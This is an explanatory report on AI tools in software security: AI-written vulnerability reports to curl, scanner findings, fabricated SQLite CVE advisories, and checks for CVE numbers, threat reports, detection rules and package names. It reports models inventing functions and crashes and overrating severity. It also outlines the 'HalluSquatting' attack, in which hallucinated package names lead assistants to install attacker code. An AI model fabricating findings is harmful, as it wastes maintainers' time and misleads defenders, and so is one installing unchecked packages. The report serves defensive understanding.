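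A proof counted as inaccurate if its crash was not reproducible. A patch counted as inaccurate if it didn't build, repaired no known flaw, or was surplus. A patch that built but failed the functional tests earned no points, but it did not lower the team's accuracy, because developers normally revise such patches. Teams could also earn extra points by linking a proof to its patch or to a warning, but they lost points for a wrong link.

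A patch could earn points only if it stopped every crashing input that any team or the organisers had found for that flaw, which made it harder to pass by blocking a single input. The rules also banned patches that hid a fault, for example by removing every call that frees memory so that a program could not free the same memory twice. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), the organisers also checked the patches by hand after the competition.

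Theori, a security company, submitted many invalid patches on a few challenges, and only 31.7% of its patches were accurate. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the multiplier lowered its score by 16.3 points and dropped it from second place to third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits.

Theori's approach also produced three correct patches without a proof of concept, according to Team Atlanta, whose own system could write such patches but deliberately did not. Team Atlanta had 84% of its patches accepted, and Trail of Bits had 79%. The more accurate teams generally tested patches against several proofs of concept, ran the patched program on many generated inputs, or had a model review the patch.

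The scoring was lenient by the standards of a real software project. A team lost only about 6% of its points if half its submissions were wrong, but a maintainer would have had to review every submission.

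## Handling AI-written vulnerability reports

The people who maintain open-source projects have to assess every vulnerability report they receive, and many of them do it unpaid. The best-documented case is curl, a program and library for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars and servers. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes regularly about the reports the project receives, and his posts show that the typical error in AI-written reports changed between 2025 and late 2026.

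### Invented reports

In 2019 curl started a bug bounty, which pays people who report genuine vulnerabilities. Rewards ranged from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Reports came through HackerOne, which runs such programmes for many organisations.

In May 2025, someone reported a new attack on curl's code for HTTP/3, the latest version of the protocol that carries web pages. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts the case from a talk by Stenberg. The report included a proof of concept and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program while it runs. But the supposedly faulty function did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg's slides for a later talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), add that the crash never happened. Searching the code for the function's name would have exposed the report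 immediately, but Stenberg had little experience of such reports at the time and says he wasted far too long on it.

By July 2025, curl was receiving about two vulnerability reports a week. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were AI slop and that only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. The share of genuine reports had once been about one in six, and by early 2026 he put it at one in 20 or 30. Obvious slop can't explain the whole fall, because if a fifth of the reports were slop and the rest were as good as before, about 13% would still have been genuine. Stenberg also saw more poor reports that he could not identify as AI-written, though he often suspected they were.

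The project announced the end of the bounty in January 2026 and stopped using HackerOne. It asked for reports by email or through GitHub, but these channels worked less well, and in March it went back to HackerOne without restoring the rewards.

### Better reports from March 2026

The reports improved after the return. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem and that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back to 15–16%. Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and the rate kept rising. On one day in May, curl received 18 reports, as many as in two months of 2024, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 18 May 2026. By autumn, Stenberg described invented reports as "practically gone" in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and the posts around it, although all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent.

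Better models are a more likely explanation for the decline in slop than the end of the bounty, although Stenberg had suspected that people sent slop for the money. The bounty closed on 1 February, and a few days later he wrote that the early data showed little difference. At his talk, an audience member described a 600% increase in AI-written reports at a project that had never paid rewards. In an informal poll, maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Django, also told him they were seeing the same trend of more and better reports.

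GitHub and Apple, which pay rewards for reports, were still complaining of worthless ones in 2026, so rewards may still be part of the problem. Curl stopped paying rewards at almost the same time as the AI tools improved, so its record alone isn't enough to separate the effects of the two changes.

### Real bugs reported as vulnerabilities

The newer reports usually describe real behaviour, but often call it a vulnerability when it crosses no security boundary.

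In May 2026, a person with access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, used it to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". According to Stenberg (2026) in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, the security team spent several hours on them and accepted one, with low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false positives because curl's documentation already described the behaviour. The model had rechecked every candidate by rereading the source code, which can confirm what the code does but not whether the documentation warns users about it. The report also described about 20 bugs that the model did not consider vulnerabilities, almost all of them real.

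In June, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits reviewed curl for a week, apparently with OpenAI's models. In an email of 12 June 2026, Stenberg counted 22 issues, one of which curl was then treating as a confirmed vulnerability. So the pattern is not limited to Anthropic's models.

The largest batch came from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans open-source projects. A curl maintainer enrolled the project in October 2026, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Anthropic's analysis rated one of them medium and the other 44 low. The maintainers reached these verdicts:

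| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong way round | 1 |

In the last case, curl's code was correct, and a maintainer who trusted the scanner's explanation and merged its proposed patch would have created the flaw the scanner reported.

Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) were real problems, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of the findings, compared with about 43% of the reports curl received earlier in the year. Part of that difference arose because curl had recently raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability.

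### Why severity is hard to judge

Code alone doesn't show what its users expect of it. According to Stenberg, AI tools often build strange combinations of curl's many options that real applications are unlikely to use. In other cases, the odd result happens every time, so any developer would notice it long before release. All 45 findings from OSS Scanner came with a reproducer, but a reproducer can't establish whether the behavior would be a problem in practice.

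Three faults that curl fixed in June 2026 show how small the difference between a vulnerability and an ordinary bug can be. All involved an unwanted dot at the end of a web address. One made curl mistake a numerical address for a name when it checked a server's certificate, and another disrupted the code that remembers which sites require encryption. The third let a site such as "example.co.uk." set a cookie for the whole of "co.uk.", and curl could then send that cookie to unrelated sites. Stenberg identifies only the cookie fault as a vulnerability.

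People also find it hard to tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. One Friday in April, the curl team confirmed a vulnerability and then withdrew it as "just a bug", according to Stenberg's email of 18 April 2026. Human reporters also had a reason to exaggerate severity while the bounty existed, since a critical flaw paid 20 times as much as a minor one.

### A serious flaw from the same scanner

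Two months before the batch of 45, an Anthropic researcher used OSS Scanner to find a flaw in curl, CVE-2026-92392. It was the first curl vulnerability since October 2023 to be rated "high", which is one step below "critical".

Curl keeps a record in memory for each transfer. The attack begins when someone uploads a file to a malicious server over HTTP/2, a version of the web protocol that can carry several transfers on one connection. The server pauses the upload, sends part of a reply and cancels the transfer, but leaves the connection open. Curl ends the transfer but wrongly keeps a pointer to its record. The application then frees the record's memory and starts to shut curl down. As it shuts down, curl allocates memory for incoming data, and this memory can be in the same place as the old record. The server can then overwrite the record, including the address of a function that curl is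 about to call, and run its own code on the victim's computer.

The attack works only if the upload is about 135 kilobytes and the victim's system allocates memory in a particular order, and the attacker has only about 23 bytes for the payload. Stenberg expects that most attempts would only crash the program, so the team did not rate the flaw critical.

The curl team confirmed the report within hours on 15 September and brought the next release forward by two weeks. The researcher had supplied a complete packaged environment that reproduced the attack. The Mythos scan covered the HTTP/2 code and reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities, so it missed this flaw if the code already contained it in May.

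After November's batch, Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the scanner's findings remained so trivial. That is understandable, but a project that leaves such a service will miss the occasional serious finding unless someone else reports it.

### Confirmation rates in Project Glasswing

Anthropic runs a much larger search of the same kind, Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026. It gives partner organisations access to Mythos Preview and also scans open-source projects itself. Its disclosure dashboard of 2 November lists 37,966 candidate findings by its models (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 6,009 (94.2%) valid.

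The firms' 94% and curl's 11% measure different things. The firms' figure includes duplicates of known flaws and findings marked "won't fix", which are real bugs that the maintainers may leave alone, for example because no attacker could use them. By this broader definition, curl's rate for OSS Scanner was about 91%. The two results are therefore compatible, and a project should expect its own confirmation rate to be far below 94%.

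The rate also leaves out the 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent to maintainers without an outside review, which were 63% of the 5,087 reported to them. Some maintainers had asked for direct reports. The firms started with the findings that looked most serious, so the rate may not hold for the 31,590 that nobody outside had examined.

Here too, models' severity ratings are less reliable than their judgments of whether a vulnerability is real. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), covers 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers judged 90.6% of them valid, but agreed that only 62.4% were high or critical. Maintainers are stricter still. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) compares the model's ratings with the maintainers' for findings where both were public in September. The model had rated 91.5% of these high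 or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The gap may be different for findings whose maintainers had not published a rating.

Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. He doubted Anthropic's rate of valid findings, then 91.4%, because the public ledger contained 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines "withdrawn" to include findings that duplicated a known issue and entries that staff replaced after editing the details. Some of the 245 were therefore real flaws. Without a breakdown, the withdrawn count can't show whether Garrity was right.

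Duplicate reports take up maintainers' time even when the flaw is real. In November, Anthropic lowered its count of reported findings after discovering that many duplicated its own earlier ones.

### Few published or exploited entries

By 2 November, projects had patched only 629 of the 5,087 reported findings, and the whole programme had produced 230 CVE records and 503 advisories on GitHub. There are reasons other than false findings for these low numbers, so they do not show that most of the findings were false.

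Anthropic normally withholds the details of a flaw for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner, to give users time to update. Some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory. Others are overloaded, and several asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In May the company estimated that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

Patching speed depends heavily on the people available, and projects with paid staff move faster. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses that used another Anthropic tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 in three weeks.

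Evidence of attacks is a poor test too. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 1,061 published vulnerabilities that researchers had found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), close to the 1.4% for all vulnerabilities in the period. Of 126 from Glasswing, attackers had exploited one, a flaw in the publishing software Ghost. At the general rate, the expected number would be about 1.8, with a 47% chance of one or none.

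An unexploited flaw may be real but unattractive to attackers, or users of the affected software may have updated in time. Attacks also come to light slowly. Among flaws that VulnCheck first listed as exploited in early 2026, the median delay after publication was 80 days. Garrity acknowledges this delay but concludes that the evidence so far does not justify the alarm around AI-found vulnerabilities. His conclusion is a fair criticism of claims about danger, but it does not show that the findings were wrong.

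Outsiders still can't check most of Anthropic's unpublished findings. The company publishes a hash of each one that it has reported or plans to report, which will let readers confirm later that nobody changed the details, but the hash doesn't show whether the finding is true.

### What a confirmed vulnerability costs

The cost to a project depends on how long each report takes and how many reports it must read to find a real one. If people spend h hours on each report and a share p of the reports are confirmed, they read 1/p reports for each real vulnerability on average, so

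hours per confirmed vulnerability = h / p

Stenberg's figures from July 2025 give a range for h. Three or four people handled each report, usually spending about 30 minutes each but sometimes as long as three hours. The table applies three values from that range to curl's confirmation rates.

| Time per report | 4% confirmed (around the end of 2025) | 11% confirmed (OSS Scanner) | 15% confirmed (spring 2026) |
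|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours (three people, 30 minutes each) | 38 hours | 14 hours | 10 hours |
| 4 hours (four people, one hour each) | 100 hours | 36 hours | 27 hours |
| 12 hours (four people, three hours each) | 300 hours | 109 hours | 80 hours |

If each report takes the same time to handle, maintainers spent almost four times as much effort per real vulnerability at the end of 2025 as in the following spring. But their total workload grew, because it depends on the number of reports and not on their quality. At four hours each, two reports a week take eight hours. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) gives a rate of more than one report a day in May 2026, which would take at least 28 hours a week. Some members of curl's security team may have only three hours a week for the project.

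Better reports also take longer to judge. In his October slides, Stenberg put the work at "hours to days per issue". An invented report fails as soon as someone looks for the function or runs the proof of concept. A good report passes those checks, and then someone who knows the project has to judge its severity. If the time per report doubled from four hours to eight, each confirmed vulnerability would take 53 hours at the 15% rate. That is still about half the figure for the end of 2025, but the weekly load would be 56 hours.

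These figures cover only the assessment. For a confirmed flaw, the team must also write a patch, work out which versions are affected and publish an advisory. The formula also leaves out ordinary bugs, which are worth fixing. At four hours a report, counting the 36 bugs in the November batch reduces the time to a little over four hours per real problem.

Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, a security company that sells competing tools. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes per finding, reviewing them came to $128,000 of engineering time, roughly 400 times the price of the scan. A person who scans someone else's software pays for the scan but not the review.

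### Rules for accepting reports

Projects have responded by changing their rules on who may report a flaw and how. Most of the new rules also keep out some people whose reports the projects would want.

| Rule | Where | Whom it excludes or harms |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters must declare their use of AI | curl | Honest reporters, if the project then discounts their work; the others stopped admitting it after three or four reports |
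| Bans and lower reputation scores | curl, on HackerOne | Established researchers with a reputation to lose; newcomers can open another account |
| A fee, refunded if the report is valid | Considered by curl | People who can't or won't pay in advance |
| No rewards | curl, from February 2026 | Researchers who report flaws for a living |
| A working proof of concept | GitHub, from May 2026 | People who find real flaws that are hard to trigger |
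| A cap on submissions | Apple | The most productive researchers |
| Public handling of reports | Linux kernel, curl | Nobody, but users are exposed until a fix is ready |
| A month without reports | curl, July 2026 | Everyone |

According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), GitHub requires a proof of concept to show a concrete effect on security, so a bare crash isn't enough. That requirement would have kept out most of curl's 45 findings if the sender had applied it honestly. It works only if somebody runs the proof, since the invented HTTP/3 report included one too. It also shifts work to reporters, who must do more before GitHub will accept a flaw found by reading the code, as o3's was in Heelan's experiment. The queue kept growing despite the rule, and in July GitHub (2026) announced further changes to its programme.

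Apple limited the number of reports that each researcher could send and imposed a 30-day wait, although researchers can ask for a higher limit. The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*, which summarises a Financial Times report, describes how the limit stopped Bynario, an Italian start-up, from reporting a flaw that could give an attacker full control of a Mac. Bynario had used ChatGPT to find the flaw, and its chief executive estimated that it was worth $100,000 to $200,000 on the black market. Apple has since contacted Bynario. A cap on the number of reports restricts a firm with many good findings as much as one that sends many low-quality reports.

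Delays can also drive good researchers away. Shubham Shah, co-founder of the security company Assetnote, told Help Net Security that he could not see himself continuing to send original research to certain programmes, because they could not tell him apart from someone with no credibility.

In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because many people were finding the same bugs with the same tools. He argued that bugs found with AI are "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware. The kernel documentation now tells reporters to treat any bug they found with AI as public, and notes that most reports to the security team concern ordinary bugs. Reports must also include a verified reproducer.

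His argument is strong for bugs that every scan turns up, but some findings are rare, such as the second kernel flaw that o3 found in Heelan's experiment. A public report of such a flaw could tell attackers something they would not have found themselves.

Curl's rule of 26 October sorts vulnerability reports by severity, regardless of how the reporter found the flaw. Reports of low and medium severity go into its public issue tracker, where anyone can help assess them, and only high and critical ones stay private on HackerOne. Over 90% of reports in recent years fell below "high". The rule relies on reporters rarely underrating serious flaws, because an underrated flaw would become public immediately. Stenberg says this is "basically unheard of", and a reporter who is unsure can still use HackerOne. He accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws.

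Curl cannot simply refuse every low-severity report. If it declined to give a genuine vulnerability a CVE number, the reporter could appeal and another organisation could assign one. Curl has instead begun to set a higher bar for what counts as a vulnerability.

Curl's most drastic measure was to pause all vulnerability reports in July. The maintainers returned to features and documentation, and Stenberg received only one report at his private address and ignored it. No emergency followed, but he wrote at the end of the month that it was too early to know whether attackers had gained from the pause. A researcher reported CVE-2026-92392 six weeks after curl began accepting reports again. If the researcher had found it in early July, the pause could have delayed the fix by several weeks.

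Stenberg also asks reporters to read the documentation before submitting and to write the first paragraph themselves, explaining the flaw and its harm in a few sentences. He argues that a person who cannot write that paragraph does not yet understand the problem. Anyone who has done the work can meet both requests, and reading the documentation would have removed the three false positives in the Mythos report. But the requests depend on reporters' goodwill, and AI can write a short opening paragraph as easily as a long report.

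## Checking vulnerability numbers, threat reports, detection rules and package names

Curl's maintainers could check each report against code they knew well, but most people who act on a vulnerability never read the code. They get a CVE number, an internet address to block or the name of a package to install, and rely on its public entry. A model can invent such an identifier or attach a real one to the wrong thing. Looking up the identifier catches many of these errors, but not when someone has already added the invented one to the public catalogue.

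### CVE numbers from memory

Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, asked ChatGPT to write an advisory for each of 100 real CVE numbers and 100 fake ones that had no entry in the US National Vulnerability Database. An advisory is a short notice giving the affected product, severity, date and description of the flaw. One evaluator judged whether a reader might believe each advisory, and found 96% of those for real numbers and 97% of those for fake numbers believable.

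Those figures measure how convincing the text was. When the evaluator compared ChatGPT's advisories for real vulnerability numbers with the originals, 95% described something entirely different, and none was close to a match. ChatGPT also flagged none of the fake numbers. The prompt for the advisories asked for the labelled fields "without other text", which left no place for a warning about an unrecognised number.

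ChatGPT did much better at matching advisories to CVE numbers, giving the right number for 94 of 100 real advisories. An advisory includes the product's name and versions, which probably give a model more information than a CVE number alone.

These results are old, but newer models still recall records incorrectly, as Sonnet-5 did in the test by Hu and colleagues. A search of the database would have exposed all 100 fake numbers that Abdullah and colleagues used. But it would not have caught the invented flaws that were in the database in the last week of July 2026.

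### How a CVE record is made

Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign CVE numbers. Many are software suppliers that cover their own products. If a supplier is not an authority, requests for numbers for its products normally go to MITRE, the US non-profit that runs the programme and acts as the authority of last resort.

MITRE asks anyone requesting a vulnerability number from it to identify the affected product, classify the flaw and state a good-faith belief that it is real and new. Before publishing, MITRE assesses the evidence "to the extent practical". Each record needs at least one public reference with information about the flaw, but in practice this can be a page that the submitter wrote.

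Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, authorities are to assign a number when they have reasonable evidence of a vulnerability. If an authority still cannot decide after a good-faith effort, it should err on the side of assigning one, so that people can identify and discuss the issue. An authority of last resort may skip notifying suppliers that are not authorities themselves to save effort.

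The record then passes to the National Vulnerability Database, run by the US standards agency NIST. NIST used to try to enrich every record with details such as a severity score and a list of affected products. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST staff enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, more than in any earlier year, but the agency stopped trying to enrich them all in April 2026 (NIST, 2026). It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to exploit, flaws in software that the US government uses, and flaws in critical software such as browsers and operating systems, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also adds details to some records.

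A vulnerability record can be published and enriched without anyone reproducing the flaw. Enrichment makes the record more useful to software, but may also make it look better checked than it is.

### Invented flaws in SQLite

SQLite is a small database engine built into phones, browsers and televisions, with billions of installations. In late July 2026, a new GitHub repository published a batch of advisories, many of them about SQLite, and some soon became CVE records. The security company JFrog examined six in detail, comparing each claim with SQLite's source code and then running the supplied proof of concept on a clean build with a memory-error detector switched on (Berger, 2026, *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*).

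| Record | Severity score | Evidence in the advisory | What JFrog found | Proof of concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51302 | 9.8 | A function in version 3.41.0 | SQLite gained the function only in 2025, after that version | Ran normally |
| CVE-2026-51303 | 9.8 | A repair in version 3.51.3 | The file did not change in that release | Invalid database command |
| CVE-2026-51300 | 9.1 | Two line numbers | A comment and an unrelated memory allocation | Ran normally |
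| CVE-2026-51297 | 8.8 | A function in version 3.41.0 | That version did not have the function | Malformed input |
| CVE-2026-51296 | 7.5 | Lines 3555 and 3575 of a file | The file had 2,706 lines | Failed while SQLite read the input |
| CVE-2026-51304 | 7.5 | A function with one argument | The real function needs another | Ran normally |

JFrog also audited all 55 advisories in the repository and concluded that 54 were complete fabrications and one described a real bug with unverified details. The evidence is strongest for the six in the table. A detector of AI-written text classed the advisories as AI-generated, but such detectors are weak evidence, and the code comparison doesn't depend on them. Not every advisory had reached the official catalogue, so 54 is the number of invented advisories, not the number of invented entries in the US database.

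A package maintainer had caught part of the batch two days before JFrog published. On 28 July, Nair (2026) opened *CVE-2026-51298 sqlite*, a high-severity ticket for Fedora, a Linux distribution. The maintainer, Petr Khartskhaev, closed it as "not a bug" less than five hours later. He noticed that the cited lines were missing from the named version but present in SQLite's latest one, so whoever wrote the advisory had probably looked at newer code and named the wrong release. The missing lines showed only that the advisory was wrong about the version, so he also checked the newer code. There, the function returned immediately after each point where it freed memory, which ruled out the claimed flaw.

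Red Hat initially gave CVE-2026-51302 the maximum severity score of 10.0 and cut it to 7.6 by the next day. The Dutch national cyber security centre issued a warning and later withdrew it, explaining that a language model had hallucinated the flaw, according to Security.NL's *'Kritiek beveiligingslek' in SQLite blijkt door AI gehallucineerd te zijn*.

MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch on 31 July, Coopersmith (2026) told a security mailing list in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*. Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, pointed out that most authorities work on an honour system when they assign numbers for other people's code, because they lack the money, software or technical details to check each request.

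### Who should have checked

Richard Hipp, the creator of SQLite, complained in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (2026) that MITRE accepts vulnerability records from anyone without validation but demands extensive validation to remove one. He said that MITRE had never contacted SQLite's developers, and credited the removal of the SQLite records to pressure from others.

One participant replying to his post compared MITRE to a librarian, or a newspaper that records what people have said without vouching for it. On that view, users are wrong to treat a CVE number as confirmation. Another replied that MITRE had assigned these numbers itself and was therefore responsible for their accuracy. The current rules favour the second view, since an authority is supposed to have reasonable evidence before it assigns a number, though the authority decides what is reasonable. Comparing the cited function with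 the named version would have been an easy test for most of the six SQLite records.

SQLite could become a numbering authority and control its own records. Curl did this, but Hipp decided the process was too much work. Small projects that don't become authorities depend on whoever handles requests for them.

MITRE plans to verify which requests really come from a supplier, ask submitters for better data and add technology to help assess claims, and had scheduled these improvements for the second half of 2026. On 22 September, CISA published a framework for better CVE data. Its proposed measures include the share of records that meet set quality criteria and how often records need correction, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the framework sets no targets or deadlines. At its August meeting, the CVE Board (2026), which oversees the programme, created a group to look at duplicates,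 credit and related concerns about AI-assisted discovery. The minutes do not mention the SQLite records.

### What an invented record can set off

A typical vulnerability scanner lists the software installed on a computer and compares the versions with those in CVE records, without testing for the flaw itself. If an invented record includes SQLite 3.41.0, every computer with that version can produce an alert. Rerunning the scanner produces the same alert because it has matched the version correctly.

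A patching system may then sort the alerts by severity, putting an invented flaw scored 9.8 ahead of a real one scored 7.5. In some companies, the system also opens a ticket for it automatically. The record for CVE-2026-51303 came with a false claim that version 3.51.3 contained a repair. A team that upgraded could close the ticket believing it had fixed a real flaw. The upgrade might do no harm, but the team would have postponed other work for it.

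Coding agents could make this worse. Berger warns that an agent asked to repair an invented flaw may search for a function that does not exist, or change correct code to match the description. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, considers agents the systems most likely to be fooled. Neither reports an actual case. Hipp relays contrary evidence from SUSE, a Linux company, which ran many of the records through Claude and was told they were "fabricated".

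The two positions are compatible because the tasks were different. SUSE wanted to know whether the records were valid. An agent told to repair CVE-2026-51302 is asked to assume that the flaw exists, and models challenge a premise less often when the request assumes it. The records also contained specific errors that a model could check, such as a line number beyond the end of a file, and a better-written fake would contain fewer. A sensible workflow would ask the agent to reproduce the flaw first and let it stop without producing a patch if it can't.

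Removing a record does not remove every copy of its contents. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51300* page explains that the flaw is fictitious and that the record has been rejected, but the description at the top still begins "A flaw was found in SQLite" and describes an attack. A program that extracts only the description will miss the correction.

Invented records are probably still rare. Authorities had published more than 67,000 records in 2026 by mid-September, so even if all 54 inventions had entered the catalogue, they would have made up about 0.08% of the total. Nobody has measured how many others went unnoticed. Invented records can also make up a very large share of one product's new records in a single week. Hipp advised readers to assume that new SQLite records were probably fake. That was reasonable at the time but would be dangerous as a permanent rule, because readers would also dismiss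 records of real flaws.

Publication dates in CVE records also need care. Gooding (2026), in *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*, reports that an old system causes the errors and that MITRE plans to retire it in 2027. Until then, a program that holds back very new records for extra checks may use the wrong date.

### Threat reports

Threat intelligence is information about attackers, such as which groups are active, which flaws they exploit and which internet addresses their software contacts. Analysts publish much of it as long prose reports, and companies want models to turn these into lists that security software can use. An error in these lists can lead defenders to pursue the wrong group or block a customer's address.

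Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested three leading models of the time on 350 threat reports. The models performed inadequately on reports of realistic length, gave inconsistent answers when asked again, and were overconfident. Adding examples to the prompt and training the models further only partly improved the results. The overconfidence is a particular problem because an analyst with hundreds of reports would like to check only the answers given with low confidence.

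The models have since been replaced, so the error rates don't show how well models perform in late 2026. Better reading would not solve the problem with the Dutch warning about SQLite, because a model could have extracted the CVE number and severity perfectly and still passed on an invented flaw. Checking an extracted fact against the report can confirm that the model read it correctly, but confirming that the report is right requires a source that did not copy from it.

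### Detection rules

An intrusion detection system watches network traffic and raises an alert when something matches one of its rules. Analysts write most rules by hand, in a strict format. This one, written as an illustration for the open-source system Suricata, looks for requests to a vulnerable page on a company's server:

```
alert http $EXTERNAL_NET any -> $HOME_NET 8080 (msg:"Request to vulnerable export page"; flow:established,to_server; http.uri; content:"/export.php"; sid:1000001; rev:1;)
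```

The part before the brackets covers traffic from outside the company to port 8080 inside it, and the part within them gives the text to search for. If a model wrote port 80 by mistake, the rule would pass Suricata's syntax check but miss every attack on port 8080. If the model left out the page name, the rule would also pass, but it would raise alerts for ordinary visitors.

*Beyond the Syntax* (Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues, 2026) studies this gap with a system in which open models draft rules from CVE descriptions, a list of the devices on a network and, where available, proof-of-concept code. Suricata or a similar tool checks the syntax, and the model receives any error message and tries again. A human expert can then ask for changes.

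Models with at least 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, consistently wrote valid detection rules, while those with 4 billion or fewer were largely useless. But ten experts who reviewed the rules considered them only partially deployable, because they were often not specific enough and 12% of cases contained hallucinated logic. The experts accepted the models as help with drafting and checking rules, but not for writing them independently. They gave the system 67 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, close to average.

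The researchers contacted 137 people, received 17 responses and kept the ten with the most expertise, so the opinions come from a small group that chose to take part. The result also gives little evidence about the strongest commercial models, because the system ran only open ones. Still, more syntax checking can't remove the limitation the experts complained about. Di Filippo and colleagues reviewed 11 earlier systems and found that most had no dedicated syntax checker and ten had no way for a human to give feedback.

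Such a system also inherits errors from its inputs. Even a perfect translation of one of the invented SQLite records would have produced a rule for an attack that does not work. The rule would never catch a successful attack, though it might raise alerts about harmless traffic. Before using a rule, a team should replay a recording of the real attack and a sample of ordinary traffic to check that only the attack triggers it.

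### Package and repository names

Programmers build software from packages, pieces of code they download by name from public registries. A model that writes code may suggest a package that does not exist. Normally the installation fails and the programmer finds another package. But an attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can register one and upload harmful code under it. The next person who installs that package on an assistant's suggestion gets the attacker's code.

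*'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in July that researchers had demonstrated such an attack against popular AI assistants and made them run code of the attacker's choosing. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under one person's control. The method suits botnets because one registered name can reach everyone whose assistant makes the same mistake, without the attacker having to contact any victim. The danger grows when an assistant can install software itself, since a person may not check the name first.

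*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2024) measured how often 16 models invented package names in 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. The average share of suggested packages that did not exist was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models. These models are all out of date, and current rates may be much lower. The more lasting finding is that invented names recur, which makes them better targets for attackers. When the researchers repeated a sample of the prompts ten times, 43% of the invented names came back every time.

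Checking that the package exists works only until an attacker registers the name. After that, the check passes and the attacker's package is installed. Defences that don't rely on the model's choice of name are safer. A company can let its agents install only packages from an approved list, or only those in a project's lock file, which records the exact versions already in use and a fingerprint of each. A person can also check each new package name against the official documentation before approving it. Running new code in an isolated container without passwords or keys limits the damage if these checks fail.

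### The lookup each identifier needs

Ordinary software, not the model, should do the lookup and record the result. The lookup also needs to check sources beyond those where anyone can create an entry.

| Identifier | Where to look | What a match leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| CVE number | The current CVE record, including whether it is rejected or disputed, then the supplier's own security page | Whether the flaw affects this installation |
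| Function, file or line number | The source code of the named version, then the latest one | Whether the code is actually faulty |
| Severity score | The organisation that assigned it and its reasons | How serious the flaw is for this user |
| Address, domain or file fingerprint in a threat report | The original report, then an independent source and the organisation's own logs | Whether the attacker still uses it |
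| Detection rule | Recorded attack traffic and ordinary traffic | Variants of the attack that the recording lacks |
| Package or repository name | The project's official documentation, the lock file or an approved list | Whether the genuine package contains a flaw |

Berger treats a missing entry on the supplier's page as a warning sign. SQLite's developers keep a careful list, but other suppliers publish late or not at all. A missing entry is therefore a reason to examine the code or run the proof of concept, but is not enough to dismiss the record.

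## Triaging security alerts

Each time a detection rule matches, it raises an alert that someone has to judge. Large organisations can receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, and very few of them come from a successful attack. Many of the harmless ones come from rules that worked as intended. For example, a rule that flags logins from unusual places will flag an employee who is travelling.

During triage, an analyst or a model looks for activity related to an alert, such as what else the same account did around that time, then closes the alert or escalates it for closer investigation.

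Closing a real alert is usually a worse mistake than escalating a harmless one. If a model escalates a harmless alert, an analyst loses some time and then corrects the mistake. If it closes an alert from a real attack, usually nobody looks at that alert again and the attacker can carry on. A penetration-testing agent often learns from the target's response that its guess was wrong, but a model that closes an alert gets no such feedback.

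### Five ways to investigate the same alerts

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (October 2026), Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues measured both mistakes with a benchmark called ALERT-BENCH. They replayed four days of recorded computer and network activity, which included a multi-stage attack, through Wazuh. This open-source system stores logs, applies detection rules and lets analysts search the results. Of the 1,247 alerts in their sample, 225 came from the attack and 1,022 were harmless. The model received one alert at a time, with no other evidence, and had to decide what to search for and when to stop.

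The model was GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and the researchers organised its reasoning in five ways.

| Method | How it works | Attack alerts missed (of 225) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then gives a verdict | 91 (40.4%) |
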